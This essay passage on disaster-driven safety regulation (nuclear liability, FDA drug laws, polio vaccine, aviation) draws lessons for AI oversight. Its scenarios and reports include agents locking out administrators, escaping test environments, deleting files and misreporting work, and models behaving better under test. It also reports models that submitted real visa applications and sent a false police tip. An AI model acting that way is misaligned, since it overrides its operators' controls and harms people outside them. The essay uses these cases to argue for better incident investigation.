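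The oil industry's experience suggests the model is hard to copy. In January 2011 the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill urged oil companies to create a safety body like INPO (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, 2011). The companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it within the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobby. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because it thinks this would damage its credibility. Ellis's slides also attribute INPO's success to a crisis that all the companies shared and one strong leader from within the industry, William Lee of Duke Power, neither of which a law can easily supply.

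### Nuclear liability as a model for AI

It might be easier to copy the insurance scheme. Trout (2024) proposes that frontier developers should be strictly liable for AI catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. As in nuclear law, their liability would be capped and they would have to insure against it. Trout expects the insurers to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter regulation, because they would lose money in a disaster.

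Trout would also make the developer's liability exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else. This keeps lawsuits simple and makes insurance cheaper. It works fairly well in nuclear power because the company that runs a reactor controls nearly everything about it. In the hospital disaster, though, the software supplier decided how much access A's agent would have. If the supplier could not be held liable, it would have less reason to restrict that access next time.

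The 2024 proposal omits the duty to help pay for another company's accident, the part of nuclear law that matters most to company B. Friedman's proposed statute includes it. The duty might affect AI developers more than it affects reactor owners, because so few developers would share the bill. A $15 billion fund comes to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, but it would cost six developers $2.5 billion each if they split it equally.

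Under the assumptions of the earlier model, B can spend $100 million a year on sharing a safety method that lowers each rival's chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. With five rivals and a $2.5 billion share, this would save B

**5 × 0.01 × $2.5 billion = $125 million a year**

so sharing would just pay. Unlike the fear of a future law, the amount would be in a statute before any disaster happened, and B's board could put it in the budget. The nuclear scheme has no reward for careful owners, since every reactor pays the same, and an AI version that copied this would still need a separate penalty on A.

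## Medicines and vaccines after sulfanilamide, Cutter and thalidomide

Nuclear companies already needed a federal licence before Three Mile Island, so the accident tightened an existing licensing system. Drug companies in 1937 could sell a new medicine without anyone's approval, much as American AI developers can now release a new model. By the end of 1962, drug companies had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each new medicine was safe and that it worked. Disasters involving single products helped bring about this change. People who want governments to approve AI models before release often cite the FDA as an example. For premise 5, it matters whether the new rules made patients safer and what drawbacks they had.

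### The elixir that nobody had tested

Sulfanilamide was a successful treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. Medical journals had already linked the solvent to kidney damage, and a few simple animal tests would have exposed the danger. The elixir killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), and many of the dead were children with sore throats.

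Selling a poisonous medicine was legal, so the FDA could seize this one only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and Massengill's contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to recover it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since June 1933. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the resulting 1938 act to examine the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with regulation. This narrative is the main alternative to the theory that industries capture their regulators. The act fits it only in part, because by 1937 Congress had settled most of the arguments over the bill but had stopped moving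 it forward.

The disaster restarted the bill and also changed its content. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, a history from a British medical defence organisation, explains that the Secretary of Agriculture reported that the deaths were an avoidable tragedy, and legislators redrafted the bill in response. They added a new legal category, the "new drug", which a company could not sell without first submitting evidence of safety. President Roosevelt signed the act eight months after the first deaths. Birkland's view that events only speed up existing trends seems too weak here, since the disaster led to the act's most important provision.

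The act applied to every company with a new drug to sell, however carefully it had tested its earlier drugs. But the requirement was fairly light. According to the National Academies, a company could start selling 60 days after it submitted its evidence unless the FDA found the drug unsafe, so inaction by the FDA was in effect permission.

This rule probably fits the failure that prompted it more closely than any other in the history of drug regulation, because almost any safety test would have stopped the elixir. The same poison has kept killing children in countries with weaker controls. In 2022, about 70 children in the Gambia died after taking cough syrups that contained diethylene glycol or a similar chemical. The United States has had no mass poisoning from this solvent in a medicine since 1937. But the cause in the Gambia was apparently contamination rather than an untested recipe,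 so checks on ingredients and factories have probably done as much to prevent such poisonings in the United States as the approval of new drugs.

### Five vaccines under suspicion

On April 12, 1955, the US government licensed six companies to make Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which contains poliovirus made harmless with formaldehyde. Some batches from one company, Cutter Laboratories in California, still contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) puts the toll at 164 people severely paralysed and ten dead, including people who caught polio from vaccinated children.

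Cutter stood out clearly in the early figures. The table gives first-month counts from the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). The sixth company's vaccine was not yet in use.

| Manufacturer | People vaccinated | Paralytic cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 409,000 | 59 | 14.4 |
| Wyeth | 776,000 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Lilly | 2,514,000 | 10 | 0.4 |
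| Parke Davis | 1,234,000 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Pitman-Moore | 461,000 | 0 | 0 |

Cutter recalled its vaccine on April 27 at the Surgeon General's request. Three days later, a group of experts advised continuing vaccination with the other companies' products. But on May 7 the Surgeon General recommended stopping all polio vaccination.

In between, a smaller group of experts had seen the companies' complete production records. Until then, companies had sent the government records only for the batches they wanted to sell, not for those they had thrown away. The full records showed that tests quite often found live virus after the formaldehyde should have destroyed all of it. Every company was using a process less reliable than its designers had believed, and Cutter was the one whose failures had reached many children. An AI developer that publishes safety tests only for the models it releases gives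 regulators similarly incomplete records. After the hospital disaster, investigators who asked for all the test results might find that company B's agent had nearly done the same thing in a test.

The pause was easier on careful companies than the 2010 drilling halt, because each could resume separately. Scientists inspected one company's plant at a time, in the order the companies had entered the business. The government cleared Parke Davis's vaccine again on May 13, Lilly's on May 15, and some of Pitman-Moore's and Wyeth's on June 1.

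The new rules required more sensitive tests on larger samples, and the government made them compulsory. It also put a scientist in each of the six companies' plants, much as some of the AI bills of December 2026 would place evaluators inside AI developers. *U.S. Tightens Standard Of Polio Vaccine*, a newspaper report from that May, mentions that some manufacturers had feared "unrealistic" standards. All six companies endorsed the final version.

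Children had to wait longer for protection. By April 27, officials had released about 10.5 million cubic centimetres of vaccine, enough for roughly that many injections. They released 1.8 million cubic centimetres in the six weeks after the new standards, as the polio season began.

Stricter testing for live poliovirus did not protect against dangers that nobody was testing for. Dhawan and colleagues note that a monkey virus called SV40 contaminated polio vaccines that millions of people received between 1955 and 1963. Researchers have not established that it harmed them, but that was luck. The government was also not entirely open about the other companies. The Public Health Service disclosed in June that one batch from Wyeth was under suspicion and that the company had withdrawn what remained of it. But according to Dhawan and colleagues, a report linking 37 cases to Wyeth's vaccine remained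 confidential.

### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA never approved it, because she thought the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. She was using the law Congress had passed after the sulfanilamide elixir.

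Thalidomide still harmed some American children, because the company had already given the drug to 1,200 doctors, and about 20,000 patients took it in what the company treated as a trial. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links 17 births of deformed children in the United States to thalidomide, while an article from the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, counts 12 victims.

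Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug companies, which began in 1959, were about money. He thought that patients paid too much and that advertising misled their doctors. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on rare diseases, reports that his original bill lacked support in the Senate. After thalidomide, legislators removed most of the provisions meant to lower prices and passed the rest in October 1962. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. It also required the FDA's explicit approval, whereas previously a company could sell a drug if the FDA didn't object.

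Kefauver wanted companies to prove that their drugs worked so that they could not charge high prices for useless ones. That requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Other parts of the law addressed what had gone wrong in the United States. The FDA drafted provisions aimed at a disaster like thalidomide, and companies now had to submit their plans for human trials and get patients' informed consent.

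The hospital disaster could have a similar result. If the AI bill furthest along in Congress that month was about jobs or chatbots for children, its sponsors might add a section on agents and pass the whole bill. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, makes the related point that too much attention to one harmful drug can hide problems in the regulator itself that predate the scandal and survive the reform.

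A rule can be good even if it doesn't address the failure that prompted it. Economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether requiring proof of a drug's effectiveness was a good rule.

### Peltzman's estimate

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing a new chemical each year in the twelve years before the 1962 law, and 16.1 a year in the eight years after it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate how much of that fall the law had caused and what it had cost patients.

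He first estimated how the industry had behaved before the law. In his model, the size of the market determines how many drugs companies want to have on sale, and each year they close part of the gap:

**new drugs this year = k × (drugs companies want on the market − drugs already there)**

Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated k at about two-thirds. He then used the model to project that companies would have introduced about 41 drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

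Next he estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for the new drugs and what they did pay. It came to $51.9 million a year for the drugs introduced in a typical year before the law and $9.9 million afterwards. Patients benefit from a drug for many years, so he converted the yearly loss of $42 million into a single sum, using an interest rate of 10 percent:

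**$42 million ÷ 0.10 = $420 million**

He weighed this against the money that the law saved people from spending on useless drugs, which he thought was close to nothing. He argued that if many new drugs had been useless, doctors would have stopped prescribing them after a few years. But drugs introduced between 1960 and 1962 averaged 8.3 percent of their market one year after launch and the same share after four years. His final estimate was a net loss of $330 million to about $400 million for each year the law was in force, similar to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions. He warned that these figures were only rough orders of magnitude.

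There are good reasons to doubt the size of the loss. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model explains that earlier drop, but he fitted it to only fifteen years of data. He also compares the United States with Britain. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many between 1966 and 1971. This suggests that the law cut the number by about 54 percent, while his model gives 66 percent for the same years. He argues that the comparison understates the effect, because British companies sold heavily in the United States and so the American law discouraged them too.

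His argument about useless drugs is weaker. Most sore throats get better whatever the patient takes, so a doctor can prescribe a worthless pill for decades and see patients recover. We would expect steady sales if the drugs worked, but also if nobody could tell whether they did.

The 1962 law required the FDA to review the drugs it had approved only for safety since 1938. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to make the first assessment of more than 3,400 of them. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 30 percent, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Many of the ineffective products were probably combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman largely left out of his calculation. Even so, it is hard to believe that the waste was close to zero when so many products did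 not work. The review also took more than twenty years, during which companies could keep selling many of these products.

The cost of approval has grown since the period Peltzman's data covers. By 1976, developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to another Cato Institute article. Development took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Some of that increase would have happened without the law, because scientists came to expect better evidence. But if an effective heart drug reaches patients three years late, some die in the meantime, and their families never learn that a drug could have saved them.

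### Disasters that never happened

Peltzman's calculation in this article also leaves out safety. That matters a great deal, because one prevented disaster could outweigh years of lost innovation.

Suppose that, without the rules, a drug disaster costing $10 billion would happen in 5 percent of years. Preventing it would be worth an average of $500 million a year, more than Peltzman's whole net loss. Yet the chance that no such disaster would have occurred in the eight years he studied is

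**0.95⁸ ≈ 66 percent**

so a researcher who looked at those eight years would most likely have found nothing for the rules to prevent. The $10 billion and the 5 percent are invented, but any study of a rare disaster has this problem.

Thalidomide is unusual because other countries approved the drug and Kelsey did not, so the harm abroad shows roughly what she prevented. If an AI regulator refused to approve company A's agent and the hospital disaster never happened, A could say for years that an overcautious official had kept a useful product from hospitals. Without a similar comparison, nobody could prove A wrong.

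The FDA is more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one, because newspapers can photograph the harmful drug's victims but not the patients who died waiting for the useful one. A regulator that wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to be slow. This bias may be less harmful for AI if the worst accident would kill far more people than any drug has, but it would still delay useful models.

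### Vioxx and the limits of approval

By 1999 the United States had one of the strictest drug approval systems in the world. That year the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck that was easier on the stomach than older ones. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not simply order a new warning, so it negotiated with Merck over the label until April 2002.

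Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found that heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.5 per 100 patients a year with Vioxx and 0.78 with a placebo. David Graham of the FDA and several colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Trials before approval are poor at finding a danger of this kind. If 1,000 patients had taken Vioxx for three months and another 1,000 had taken a placebo, researchers would have expected about four such events in the Vioxx group and two in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be chance. Among a million patients over a year, the same difference in rates means 7,200 extra events.

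Congress responded in 2007 with a law that covered every drug company. It let the FDA order new safety studies and warnings after approval, and restrict how companies sell a risky drug. It also required the FDA to build a system to detect harm using large collections of medical records. Companies had to register most trials publicly and report their results. This addressed a problem similar to the one in 1955, when officials saw records only of the successful batches.

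The law was well suited to the failure, but its effect on safety is hard to measure. A regulator that searches harder finds more side effects, so reported problems can rise even as patients become safer.

An AI agent could have a flaw as hard to find as the one in Vioxx. Suppose an agent locks out its administrators once in every 100,000 days of operation. A trial of 100 agents running for 30 days would have only a 3 percent chance of including a lockout. If 10,000 hospitals then each ran one agent, a lockout would happen about every ten days. Unlike drug companies, developers can test thousands of copies in simulated hospitals at little cost, but the simulation would have to include whatever sets off the failure.

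### An FDA for frontier models

Like the drug laws, Amodei's proposal of June 2026 and the MONITOR Act would let the government stop a model before its release. The developer would have to satisfy officials first, so regulators would not need to wait for victims before acting. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the study of the 1938 act, examined this idea with Carson Ezell in 2024 and found that it fits AI poorly in several ways. For example, regulators would struggle to define the product.

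A drug company sells the same chemical in every pill, but Company A might change its agent every few weeks, and the software supplier then decides what the agent can do inside a hospital. Officials could approve the model and still miss a danger that came from the supplier's settings. They could approve each hospital's system instead, but there would be thousands.

Checking a model at release is also too late to prevent some of the dangers, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. For these dangers, the 1962 law's rules on human trials are a better precedent than the rules on sale. A developer might have to show how it would contain a model before testing it for dangerous abilities.

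Harm from most medicines is also limited to the people who take them, whereas an AI system can hurt people who never chose to use it. In this respect Cutter's vaccine is a better comparison than thalidomide. CDC's *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* reports that investigators reviewed 260 polio cases, of which 94 were among people who had received the vaccine. The rest were relatives and others in the community, and a vaccine recipient's informed consent does little to justify the risk to them.

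The most serious difference is that AI has no accepted equivalent of a clinical trial. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, so a large difference between the groups is good evidence of what the drug does. Testers can show that a model has done something dangerous, but they can't yet show that it won't do so in situations they haven't thought of. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on the assumption that the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are at an early stage. They think regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules.

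This is a reason not to rely heavily on approval, but not a reason to wait until the science is finished. When Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, modern trial methods barely existed, and regulators did not write detailed trial standards until around 1970. Crude tests can still prevent basic failures, as an animal test would have stopped the elixir. Checking that a test environment cannot reach the internet would be just as crude, and might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

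Legislators would also have to decide what happens when a regulator has not finished its review by the deadline. Under the 1938 law, Kelsey could hold back thalidomide only by telling the company, before each deadline, that its application was incomplete. A busier official might have let the deadline pass. An AI regulator with few experts would constantly face that risk. If a missed deadline counted as approval, dangerous models could be released because nobody had time to review them, but if every model needed explicit approval, company B might wait months for its review to start.

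## Aviation after Colgan Air and the Boeing 737 MAX

Every airliner design needs government approval before it can carry passengers, much as a medicine does. But aviation also has an unusually good system for learning after approval, including from mistakes that hurt nobody, so if premise 5 holds in any industry, it should hold in this one. Two recent disasters led Congress to write rules for companies that had not failed. We can use these cases to test whether such laws add much when an industry already learns from its mistakes.

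### How one crew's near miss reaches other airlines

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington through cloud when they misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2017), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly escaped. United knew about the mistake because it had just started a programme that let crews report safety problems anonymously. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, knew too, but NASA reports that there was no way to pass the warning on to TWA and other airlines. Nobody was hiding anything, but the result was much the same as after the Leningrad reactor accident a year later, when Soviet officials deliberately kept operators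 ignorant.

The American system now works roughly like this:

1. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents and determines their probable cause.
2. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes and near misses in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.
3. The NTSB recommends changes to regulators, airlines and manufacturers, who can refuse.
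4. The FAA can turn a recommendation into a rule for every operator, or order every owner of a type of aircraft to fix a fault.

The NTSB looks for causes and leaves punishment to others. The U.S. Code bars the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use the facts its investigators collect. This separation from blame has limits, because the code also requires the board to give priority to the FBI when an accident may have been an intentional crime, and the board hears appeals from pilots whom the FAA has penalised.

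The confidential reports go to NASA because it has no role in enforcement. The reporting system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, lists four design principles: reports are voluntary, confidential and not used for punishment, and an independent body receives them. The system opened on April 15, 1976, with funding from the FAA, which also agreed to waive penalties for most people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The system had received almost 580,000 reports by the time of *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, which discusses copying it in other industries.

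The system most often fails at the third step. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. FAA data from the previous three years contained more than 15,000 cases of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other there, 85 of them very close, but nobody had acted on them. Versprille (2026), in *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision*, reports that the NTSB's head blamed inaction by government agencies, among other failures.

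The NTSB (2026) issued 50 recommendations after that collision. In February 2026 it complained that a House bill would leave many of them undone, including one to require better collision warnings in the cockpit. The board's chairwoman called the bill "watered-down" (AM 590 The Answer, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'*, 2026). In July, 18 months after the collision, the NTSB was still issuing statements about recommendations that nobody had carried out.

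### How much safer flying became, and why

Despite such failures, flying has become much safer over the long run. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that airline passengers' worldwide risk of dying per flight fell from 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement. Over the same period, jets also became far more reliable, radar and weather forecasts got better, and airlines began training pilots in simulators.

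The effect of shared data is easier to look for over a shorter period. In 1997 the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies study risks together. It aimed to cut the risk of fatal accidents in the United States by 80 percent in ten years. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) put the actual fall at 73 percent. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives 83 percent for 1998 to 2008.

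Both organisations took part in the team, so they had a reason to judge it favourably. Crashes are also so rare that ten years is a short time to measure them, and one or two more would have changed the percentage considerably. The FAA's period ended a few weeks before the Colgan Air crash of February 2009. The FAA itself gives new aircraft and new regulations part of the credit.

Airlines use shared data to improve safety technology, so the two are hard to separate. Cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground have nearly eliminated one of the deadliest kinds of airline accident. But pilots reported through voluntary programmes that the alarms sometimes sounded when nothing was wrong, and crews were learning to ignore them. Analysts combined data from many airlines to find out why, and the safety team developed two changes that reduced the false alarms. A single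 airline could have noticed the problem in its own reports but would have taken much longer to see the pattern.

Competing airlines share this information voluntarily, and by 2018 the operators contributing data accounted for 99 percent of American airline flights. But FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks the programme identified, and can watch it more closely if it has not. This arrangement is much closer to what King and Lenox recommended for the chemical industry than to what the chemical companies first set up.

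### Which accidents airlines learn from

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, tested whether airlines learn more from some accidents than from others. They collected 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories. They measured the variety of causes with an index that economists and ecologists also use for diversity:

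**variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ**

where pᵢ is the share of the causes that fall into category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

Airlines whose recent accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within accidents was associated with about 0.9 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. Experience with a particular cause did not make that cause rarer later, except in accidents that had only one cause.

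An airline executive gave an example of how this might work. Within a year, a pilot at the airline took off without having the plane de-iced, and mechanics forgot to put covers back on another plane's engines, which lost their oil in flight. Each accident alone looked like one person's mistake. When the airline considered them together, it realised that it had been pressing everybody to leave on time. Similarly, if company A's agent failed only by escaping from tests, A might fix the test environment each time. If the agent also deleted a customer's files and misreported its work, A would be more likely to ask what its training was rewarding.

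The airlines that learned more from variety in their own accidents were mainly those with simple fleets. The largest airlines, which flew many types of aircraft, did not learn more from it, but their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience. That decline does not establish that companies improve because of things that happen elsewhere, as premise 5 seems to need. The researchers measured industry experience by the total distance that all airlines had flown, which grows every year, and they acknowledge that better aircraft and stricter regulation would produce the same result.

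Lessons also don't spread automatically. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that in 1995 British Airways recommended changing the water deflector on the Concorde's landing gear. Investigators of the fatal Concorde crash in 2000 found that Air France had not made the change.

Airlines had plenty of failures to study. The twelve largest in the sample had 531 accidents and incidents in 15 years, or about three each per year, most of them not serious. As flying becomes safer, airlines have fewer failures to study, so Flight Safety Foundation (2022) urges them to learn from ordinary flights as well, which can show how crews prevent accidents.

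### Flight hours after Colgan Air

On February 12, 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The crew had let the plane get too slow. When the control column shook to warn that the wings were about to lose lift, the captain pulled it back when he should have pushed it forward. The NTSB named his response as the probable cause. It also criticised the crew's failure to watch their speed and Colgan's procedures for managing speed in icy conditions.

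The victims' families campaigned for a law, and in August 2010 Congress passed one that applied to every airline. Its best-known provision requires co-pilots to hold the same licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Co-pilots had previously needed only about 250. Colgan's captain had 3,379 hours and the co-pilot had 2,244, so the 1,500-hour requirement would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit.

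Other parts of the law fit the accident much better.

| What the law led to | Connection with the crash |
|---|---|
| 1,500 flight hours for most co-pilots | Both pilots had more |
| More realistic training in recovering from a stall | The captain did the opposite of what he should have done |
| A database of pilots' records, including failed tests | The captain had failed tests that Colgan did not know about |
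| New limits on working hours | Both pilots were probably tired, and the co-pilot had travelled overnight from Seattle |
| A safety management system at every airline | Colgan's own procedures were weak |

The best-fitting measures took longer than some others. The FAA gave scheduled airlines until March 2018 to put safety management systems in place, and it did not finish the pilot database rule until 2021.

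People still argue about the 1,500-hour requirement. The main pilots' union points out that deaths on American airlines almost disappeared after the law. But the requirement took effect in August 2013, when the passenger airlines it covered had already gone more than four years without a fatal crash. In its own analysis of the rule, the FAA could not find a measurable relationship between 1,500 hours and accidents. European airlines hire co-pilots with around 200 hours, after intensive training, and their safety record is similar.

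The Pilot Source Study, a series of papers by university researchers, examined how newly hired pilots performed in training at regional airlines. Compared with pilots hired before the law, those hired after it had more flight hours but needed extra training more often and were less likely to finish. One explanation is that many had gained their hours flying small planes in good weather, which is poor preparation for flying an airliner. Another is that airlines had fewer applicants and became less selective. Several of the researchers worked at universities that train pilots, and performance in training is only indirect evidence of whether a pilot will crash.

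Interests on both sides make the dispute harder to settle. A higher barrier to entry raises the pay of pilots who are already qualified. Regional airlines want a larger supply of pilots and blame the rule for the loss of flights to small towns. If some people in those towns drive instead, the rule may cause more road deaths, because driving is much more dangerous than flying.

In 2022 the FAA refused to let Republic Airways, a regional airline, hire graduates of its own training programme once they had 750 flight hours. Congress left the requirement in place when it renewed the FAA's powers in 2024. A rule that the victims' families fought for would be politically difficult to repeal, even if it does little good. After the hospital disaster, a requirement that sounds just as sensible, such as a minimum number of testing hours for every agent, could also last for decades. Company B, which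 tested its agent for four months longer than A did, would easily meet it.

### The 737 MAX and the 2020 certification law

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed a total of 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Under a long-standing arrangement, Boeing employees had also done much of the certification work for the FAA.

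The first crash, like that of TWA 514, had a precursor. The day before, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew regain control. The crew's written report left out important details, so the next crew did not know what they were facing.

The system for learning from accidents also worked badly after the first crash. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came 132 days after the first. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

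Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act:

- requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without the pilot's input;
- gives the FAA more say over which company employees may do certification work on its behalf, and forbids managers to put pressure on them;
- protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems;
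- tells the FAA to require safety management systems at manufacturers, as it already did at airlines.

These measures fit Boeing's failure far better than the 1,500-hour requirement fit Colgan's. The law also applied to every American manufacturer, as premise 2 predicts, but Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners. The other companies it covered mostly made engines, parts and business jets. Boeing's one major competitor, Airbus, answers mainly to European regulators, and it delivered far more planes than Boeing in 2019 and 2020. If an AI developer whose main rival is abroad caused a catastrophe, that rival could likewise gain its customers and face lighter rules.

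The act also required a modern system of cockpit alerts on any airliner that the FAA certified after December 27, 2022. Two new versions of the MAX that were still waiting for approval did not have one. That month, Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet. The exemption mainly benefited Boeing, whose failure had led to the law, though it may have been reasonable, because pilots who move between versions of a plane benefit from similar cockpits.

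### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused door opening, blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to the hole were empty. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair rivets, and someone had put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place.

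The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that FAA inspections had been ineffective at catching Boeing's repeated failures to follow its own procedures. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, an expert panel that the 2020 act had required the FAA to appoint reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees on safety. The panel also found that many employees doubted they could report a problem without retaliation.

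The door plug accident does not prove that the 2020 law failed, because the law dealt mainly with how companies design planes and get them approved, and the accident came from a mistake on the production line. The FAA also did not finish its rule on manufacturers' safety management systems until April 2024, more than three years after the act and three months after the accident. But the law's supporters had wanted to change how Boeing treated safety in general, and the panel's findings are fairly strong evidence that it had not changed in three years.

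The FAA then used an existing power to limit Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month until quality improved, and raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. Such a limit costs a company money every month, and the company can't get it lifted just by writing a new procedure. The limit placed no new burden on other manufacturers, but it probably did more to change practice at Boeing than much of the 2020 act.

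Investigators had trouble finding out what had happened in the factory and on the plane. Boeing could not produce records showing who had opened the door plug. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and no one switched it off before it recorded over the accident. Congress responded within months by requiring every airline to use 25-hour recorders, a small rule that addressed a known gap.

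### An investigation board for AI

Several groups want something like the NTSB for AI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported in September that experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described another plan in November, two months after Warner failed to get his AI Safety Board through the Senate.

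LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the AI reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers have fixed what went wrong.

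*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident, and proposed including events that could have caused harm but did not. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), this is an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, and the agencies ask developers for tamper-resistant logs and an analysis of root causes.

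Such a board would have plenty of small cases. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

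These small cases matter because AI catastrophes, like drug disasters, would be too rare to measure progress by. Suppose they happen on average once every 20 years, and a board's work halves that rate. The chance of a decade without one rises only from

**e^(−10/20) ≈ 61 percent to e^(−10/40) ≈ 78 percent**

so a quiet decade would say little about whether the board had helped. If reported near misses fell from 100 a year to 50, the difference would be visible within a year or two, provided that developers had not simply become less willing to report.

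It is less certain that small AI failures resemble the large ones. The United crew's near miss and the TWA crash had the same cause, on the same approach to the same airport. Aircraft types also stay in service for decades, so a fault that investigators find in one plane is usually worth fixing in hundreds of others. A near miss with this year's AI agent may teach developers little about next year's, which could have new capabilities.

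Aviation accidents are also limited in scale. Even the worst crash destroys one or two planes, and regulators can ground the others while investigators work. Regulators had 132 days to act between the two MAX crashes, though they used them badly. If 10,000 hospitals ran copies of company A's agent, the same flaw could appear in all of them on the same weekend. If A had published the model's weights, nobody could shut down every copy.

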